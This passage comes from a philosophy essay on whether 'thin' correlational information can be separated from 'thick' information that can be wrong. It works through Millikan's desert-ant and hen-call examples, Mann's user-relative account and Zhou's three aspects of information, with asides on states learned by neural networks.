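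The amount of information a signal carries also depends on what else could have happened. *Structural, Referential, and Normative Information* (Zhou 2021) gives an example in which a signal for one of two equally likely states carries one bit. If two more states become possible, each with its own signal, and all four are equally likely, the same signal for the same state carries two bits.

Choosing a population and a list of alternatives doesn't bring in a norm, in the sense of a standard that the unit could fail to meet. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform, and both are facts. Likewise, once we fix the population, the 8% chance doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Lean discusses a similar point about causes in *Ideal Observations*. On James Woodward's account, we have the idea of a cause because we want to control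 things, but it can still be a fact that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, even though nobody could have prevented it.

We can't say how much information the unit carries without specifying a population of cases. We need a reason to prefer one population to another, and the reasons on offer often involve functions. In *Consequences of a functional account of information*, Mann uses the cases an agent met while it was learning, because those cases shaped what it now does. If half the training pictures showed dogs, the figure is 90%, even if a cats' clinic later uses the model and the figure there is 8%.

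Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, separates choices made for convenience from choices that could turn out to be mistaken. When light hits a receptor in the eye, the cell's voltage changes and it releases less of the chemical glutamate. A scientist who picks one of these as the cell's output is hypothesising about what affects the next cell, and experiments could refute her. If the two always change together, it makes no difference which one she picks. This is a good answer for variables inside a system. But a state might also be about different things outside the system, and Heemskerk again needs functions to limit the candidates to those that help the system do something, such as recognise a face.

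The notion of thin information is still usable, but only relative to a population and a set of alternatives. Until someone specifies both, we can't use the distinction to determine what a unit carries information about. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to get thick information by adding a function to thin information, since they may already need the function to say which thin information matters.

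### The ant's way home

A desert ant wanders in search of food, but once it has found some it runs almost straight back to its nest. It can do this because it keeps a running record of how far it has gone and in what directions. Suppose it finds food 30 metres east and 40 metres north of the nest. If an experimenter then carries it 20 metres west, it still runs 30 metres west and 40 metres south, and ends up 20 metres west of the nest.

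The ant's record seems to have become wrong as soon as the experimenter moved the ant. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains misrepresentation by function, as she did for the frog. On this view, ants have such records because they matched the nest's position often enough to get ants home. This record doesn't match, so it is false, even though ants have no practice of using or correcting one another's records.

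One could object that the record is about the ant's walk, not the nest, and is therefore correct, because the ant didn't walk the last 20 metres. This is the same dispute as with the frog, and it doesn't help someone who thinks error requires a practice, since the record would still be wrong if the ant had misjudged how far it walked. Hutto and Myin would say instead that the ant's run failed but nothing in the ant was false. They then have to classify the record with smoke, which has no function it could fail to perform.

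Being able to be wrong and depending on a practice are therefore different properties, and they can occur in any combination.

| | Depends on a shared practice | Doesn't depend on one |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be wrong** | A shout of "Fire!" | The ant's record |
| **Can't be wrong** | A tail coat as a sign of a dance | Smoke as a sign of fire |

In Grice's tail coat example, the custom of dressing up for dances maintains the correlation but doesn't give the coat a standard of correctness. If a man wears one to dig his garden, the coat isn't false. If we restrict that column to signs that get their standard from a practice, the bottom cell is empty by definition, because a sign that can't be wrong has no standard of correctness.

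The term "thick" makes it easy to confuse the two properties in the table. By definition, a thick state only has to be capable of being wrong, but the usual examples are words, which also depend on a practice. Someone who therefore reserves "thick" for what a practice supports will misclassify the ant's record as thin. Keeping to the definition avoids this mistake, but calling a state "thick" then doesn't identify where its standard comes from.

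### Illegal moves and rude remarks

A state can also depend on a practice through what it is about. A chessboard could have sensors and a lamp that lights whenever a rook changes both its row and its column in one move. All such moves are illegal, so the lamp carries thin information about illegal moves, even if the players never look at it. But these moves are physically possible, and they are illegal only because people play by rules.

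Information can involve a practice and still be thin, as the lamp's does. The rules of chess make the move illegal, but they don't make the lamp a sign that could be mistaken. If players agreed next year to let rooks move diagonally, the lamp would light for legal moves, and its correlation with illegal moves would end without the lamp being wrong about anything.

One might say that the lamp tracked only the rook's path, not illegality. An experiment can support this, because changing the rule doesn't affect the lamp if the rook takes the same path. A network trained on ordinary chess might fail the same test. Its training included no games with a different rule, so a state that fires for illegal moves may depend only on the arrangement of pieces that the present rules happen to forbid.

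Rudeness is more difficult because it differs from place to place. Suppose a company trains a model to flag rude emails, using labels from an office where people think it rude to address a stranger by first name. One learned state fires on emails that do this. The company then installs the model in an office where everybody uses first names. The state now makes many errors if its function is to detect what is rude wherever the model is used, but none if its function is to detect what the first office found rude. The training emails don't settle which function it has, because they all came from the first office.

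People's practice determines whether a remark is rude on either reading, and it also shaped the state through the labels. But nobody in either office has a practice of using the state itself. A visitor who has never joined in a village's customs can still be wrong about them, and a learned state might be wrong about rudeness in the same way if training or deployment gave it a standard of correctness. The definition of thick information allows this, and the misclassification comes from sorting states by their subject matter.

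### A call with two jobs

Millikan borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If a man shops from the list and comes home without the eggs on it, he has made a mistake in his shopping. But if the list is an inventory of what he bought, and it includes eggs he didn't buy, the list is wrong. Millikan calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. She thinks some signs are both at once, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

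One of her examples is a hen's food call. It brings the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It can do that job properly only if there is food, so it also describes the place as having food. These two contents are different, because the description can be true even if the chicks don't come.

| What happens | "Here's food now" | "Come here now and eat" |
|---|---|---|
| There is food, and the chicks come and eat | True | Carried out |
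| There is food, but the chicks stay away | True | Not carried out |
| There is no food, and the chicks come | False | Not carried out |

In the second row, the call isn't wrong about anything, but it has still failed to bring about what it was for. The call can be judged by whether it is right about its subject and by whether it achieves its purpose, but the definition of thick information covers only the first standard. We could widen the definition to include instructions, but then a state could meet one standard and not the other, and "correct or incorrect?" would no longer have a single answer.

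Millikan insists that the call describes and directs at once, rather than being a description with an order attached. It leads the chicks straight to running, presumably without their forming a belief about food, combining it with a wish to eat and working out what to do. She finds the same dual role in human speech. A parent who says "No Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers" is describing what the family does and telling Johnny to do it. Much of the correction by which a community maintains its words may also describe and direct at once.

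Learned states may be both descriptions and instructions. Suppose a state in a language model indicates that a plural noun comes next, and also makes the model write one. A probe would show that the state carries this information, and an intervention would show that it affects what the model writes. Mann uses a test that goes back to Lewis's work on signalling games. If the receiver can deliberate about what to do with a signal, the signal is more like a description, and if the sender can deliberate about what to send, it is more like an instruction. If neither can, it is equally both. The layers of a network with fixed weights don't deliberate in any obvious sense, so by this test many learned states would have two standards, one as descriptions and one as instructions.

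Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the main principles of teleosemantics, combined with Millikan's claim about simple signs, imply that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu, which both describes and directs. An ordinary belief that Paris is in France would then also be an instruction, which is hard to accept. Ward (2026) sets a stricter condition for directive states, which is that they must help bring about an outcome under varying conditions, in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour. A state that always triggers the same movement would probably not qualify, and many states in a network might cause an output without directing anything.

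### Tracking and inferring

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people use "representation" for two things and should stop trying to fit both into one theory. He calls one e-representation, which depends on a state's correlation with something in the environment, and the other i-representation, which depends on a state's place in a network of inferences or functions.

One state can do both, and the results may not match. The medical state in the earlier example fires for remedies that people widely believe in, so as an e-representation it stands for popular belief. But suppose that whenever it fires, the model concludes that the patient will get better if she takes the remedy. The state then behaves in the model's inferences like the thought that the remedy works. When it fires for antibiotics as a cold treatment, it correlates with popular belief as usual, but it leads to a false conclusion.

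The distinction between thin and thick information also divides this state, but it doesn't match the distinction Price's own terms make. Correlation by itself is thin, but a fuel gauge has the job of correlating with the fuel, so something that tracks the environment may also have a standard to meet. A place in a network can also be thin, if it consists only of causes and effects. The addition network's rotations have a place of this kind, and we have seen that this doesn't settle whether 5 is a mistake. A place in a network provides a standard only if some steps count as good inferences and others as bad ones, as they do for Brandom's speakers.

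Allan Gibbard has argued that the two notions coincide for words that describe nature, though not for ethical words, because to denote something in nature is simply to track it. If he is right, tracking might be enough to determine what "horse" is about but not what "cruel" is about, and "rude" would be a hard case. Price (2023), in *Gibbard on Quasi‑realism and Global Expressivism*, finds the argument unconvincing and poorly motivated by Gibbard's own standards. Another reason for doubt is that a state can track horses and night cows together better than it tracks horses alone. Gibbard would need to say which kind of tracking counts, and the obvious way is to appeal to a function.

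### Information for a user

The distinction may have so many exceptions that we should replace it. Mann thinks the split between causal and semantic information rests on a misunderstanding of Shannon. Shannon said that the meaning of a message doesn't matter for the engineering problem, and philosophers concluded that his mathematics has nothing to do with meaning. Mann points out that an encoded signal has two meanings, one inside the other. A telegraph signal for "I love you" specifies which letters the receiving machine should print, and those letters mean that somebody is in love. Mann argues that Shannon's mathematics measures the first meaning, though not the second.

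Mann defines information relative to a user whose success depends on some condition in the world. For example, if a rat has learned that a bell nearly always comes before food, the bell carries information for the rat. The amount depends on how much more probable the bell makes food, given what the rat's behaviour already takes for granted. Lean finds a similar idea in much of the work on biological information, which treats information as something that an organism, or something like one, uses for a purpose.

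The best support for Mann comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of Shannon's mathematics that deals with tolerable error. It asks how few bits a receiver needs if mistakes have a known cost. For two equally likely states, the smallest number of bits that keeps the share of errors down to D, where D is at most one half, is

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D)

If the receiver can tolerate one error in ten, this comes to 0.53 bits, exactly what the fuel gauge that is right nine times in ten provides. Unlike mutual information, the theory also distinguishes a perfect gauge from the gauge wired backwards, because the backwards gauge is wrong every time. So information theory isn't limited to thin information.

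But we can use the theory to count errors only because somebody has already said which readings match which states of the tank. Mann would say that a user's function supplies this matching. In one of Mann's examples, slime mould cells follow a chemical trail to gather when food is scarce. Pablo Iglesias modelled this by giving each cell a penalty that rises with the angle between its path and the correct direction. Mann admits that nobody knows how steeply the penalty should rise, and that researchers would have to infer it, along with any bias in the cell, from the cell's behaviour. This brings back a familiar problem, because a cell that veers off by 20 degrees may be making an error, or the penalty may be so small that avoiding it isn't worth the effort.

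Sprevak gives another reason not to equate Shannon's quantities with thin information. Suppose a brain state represents a 70% chance of rain. The probability that the state occurs when it rains is a fact about how the brain and the weather are related, while the 70% probability is part of what the state represents. Shannon's formula applies to both. It gives the represented forecast an entropy of 0.88 bits, and that figure can be correct even if the forecast is wrong.

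Mann replaces the distinction between causal and semantic information with one between natural and intentional signs. A sign is intentional if evolution, learning or design has fitted its sender and receiver to each other, and natural if only the receiver has adapted. The same signal can be both. For example, a call between two cooperating birds is an intentional sign for them and a natural sign for a cat that overhears it. This distinction is useful for learned states because training adjusts the early and late layers of a network together. A state could therefore be an intentional sign for a later layer, while it would be a natural sign for a researcher's probe.

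Mann's account also deals well with the ant, whose record passes between parts of one animal that evolved together. But it keeps the boundary it was meant to replace. Mann follows Millikan in holding that natural signs are neither true nor false, so to decide which signs can be wrong, we have to decide which senders and receivers fit each other. Even when they fit, we still have to decide whether the sign is about flies or small dark things.

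### A love letter by telegraph

Zhou keeps more of the old distinction but divides information into three aspects. In an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a person telegraphs "I love you" to somebody 3,000 miles away. The sender will be disappointed if the letters arrive scrambled, if a different message arrives, or if the message arrives a day late. Zhou matches each disappointment to one of the three aspects.

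| Aspect | What it is | How it fails in the telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A pattern in a physical medium | The letters arrive scrambled |
| Referential | The link between the pattern and what it refers to | The message has a different meaning |
| Normative | The use for which the signal has become established | The message arrives too late to matter |

According to Zhou, each aspect depends on the one above it in the table. This helps separate cases that the simpler distinction treats as the same. A signal can refer to something without being true or false, because reference by itself is only a link, and almost any signal is linked to many things. The sound of a doorbell is linked to the visitor, the current in the wire and the vibrating metal. It is about the visitor because people made doorbells to announce visitors, so the normative aspect selects that link.

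However, Zhou uses "normative" in a different sense from the one in "normative content" here. A true message that arrives too late fails Zhou's test, and a false rumour may be useful to the person who spreads it. Correctness is therefore different from usefulness, but Zhou's three aspects don't treat it separately. Zhou also agrees with Dretske that false information isn't information. Zhou describes a lie as a mismatch between the purpose a sentence normally serves and the liar's purpose in using it. This explains what is wrong with a lie better than what is wrong with a mistake. The man who smelled the scorched spotlight used "Fire!" for its normal purpose, but what he shouted was false.

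### Clear ends and an unclear middle

A defender of the distinction can point out that most useful distinctions have unclear cases. Nobody can name the minute when day becomes night, but noon is day and midnight is night. Similarly, smoke is a clear case of thin information and a false shout is a clear case of thick information, even if we can't decide about everything in between.

Mann describes natural and intentional signs as the ends of a spectrum. An animal's movement may at first give it away to others by accident. If the animal benefits from their response, later generations may exaggerate the movement until it becomes a signal. There need not be a first generation in which the movement could be false. Perhaps a network's states change in a similar way during training, in which case Wu's middle category of statistical encoding would apply to them for much of that time. A teleosemanticist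 can accept that these differences are a matter of degree and still claim that a fully established signal can be wrong.

The answer doesn't work for the ant. Suppose a librarian sorts books into "short and cheap" and "long and expensive". A long, cheap book isn't halfway between the two groups, so accepting that their boundary is vague won't tell her where to put it. She needs separate labels for length and price. Similarly, the ant's record isn't a borderline case of either being wrong or depending on a practice.

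The hen's call and the medical state can each be judged by two standards, so we have to say which one we mean before we call either wrong. For the unit that fires on dogs and cats, the 8% and 90% figures are both exact, so we need to specify a population rather than draw a sharper distinction.
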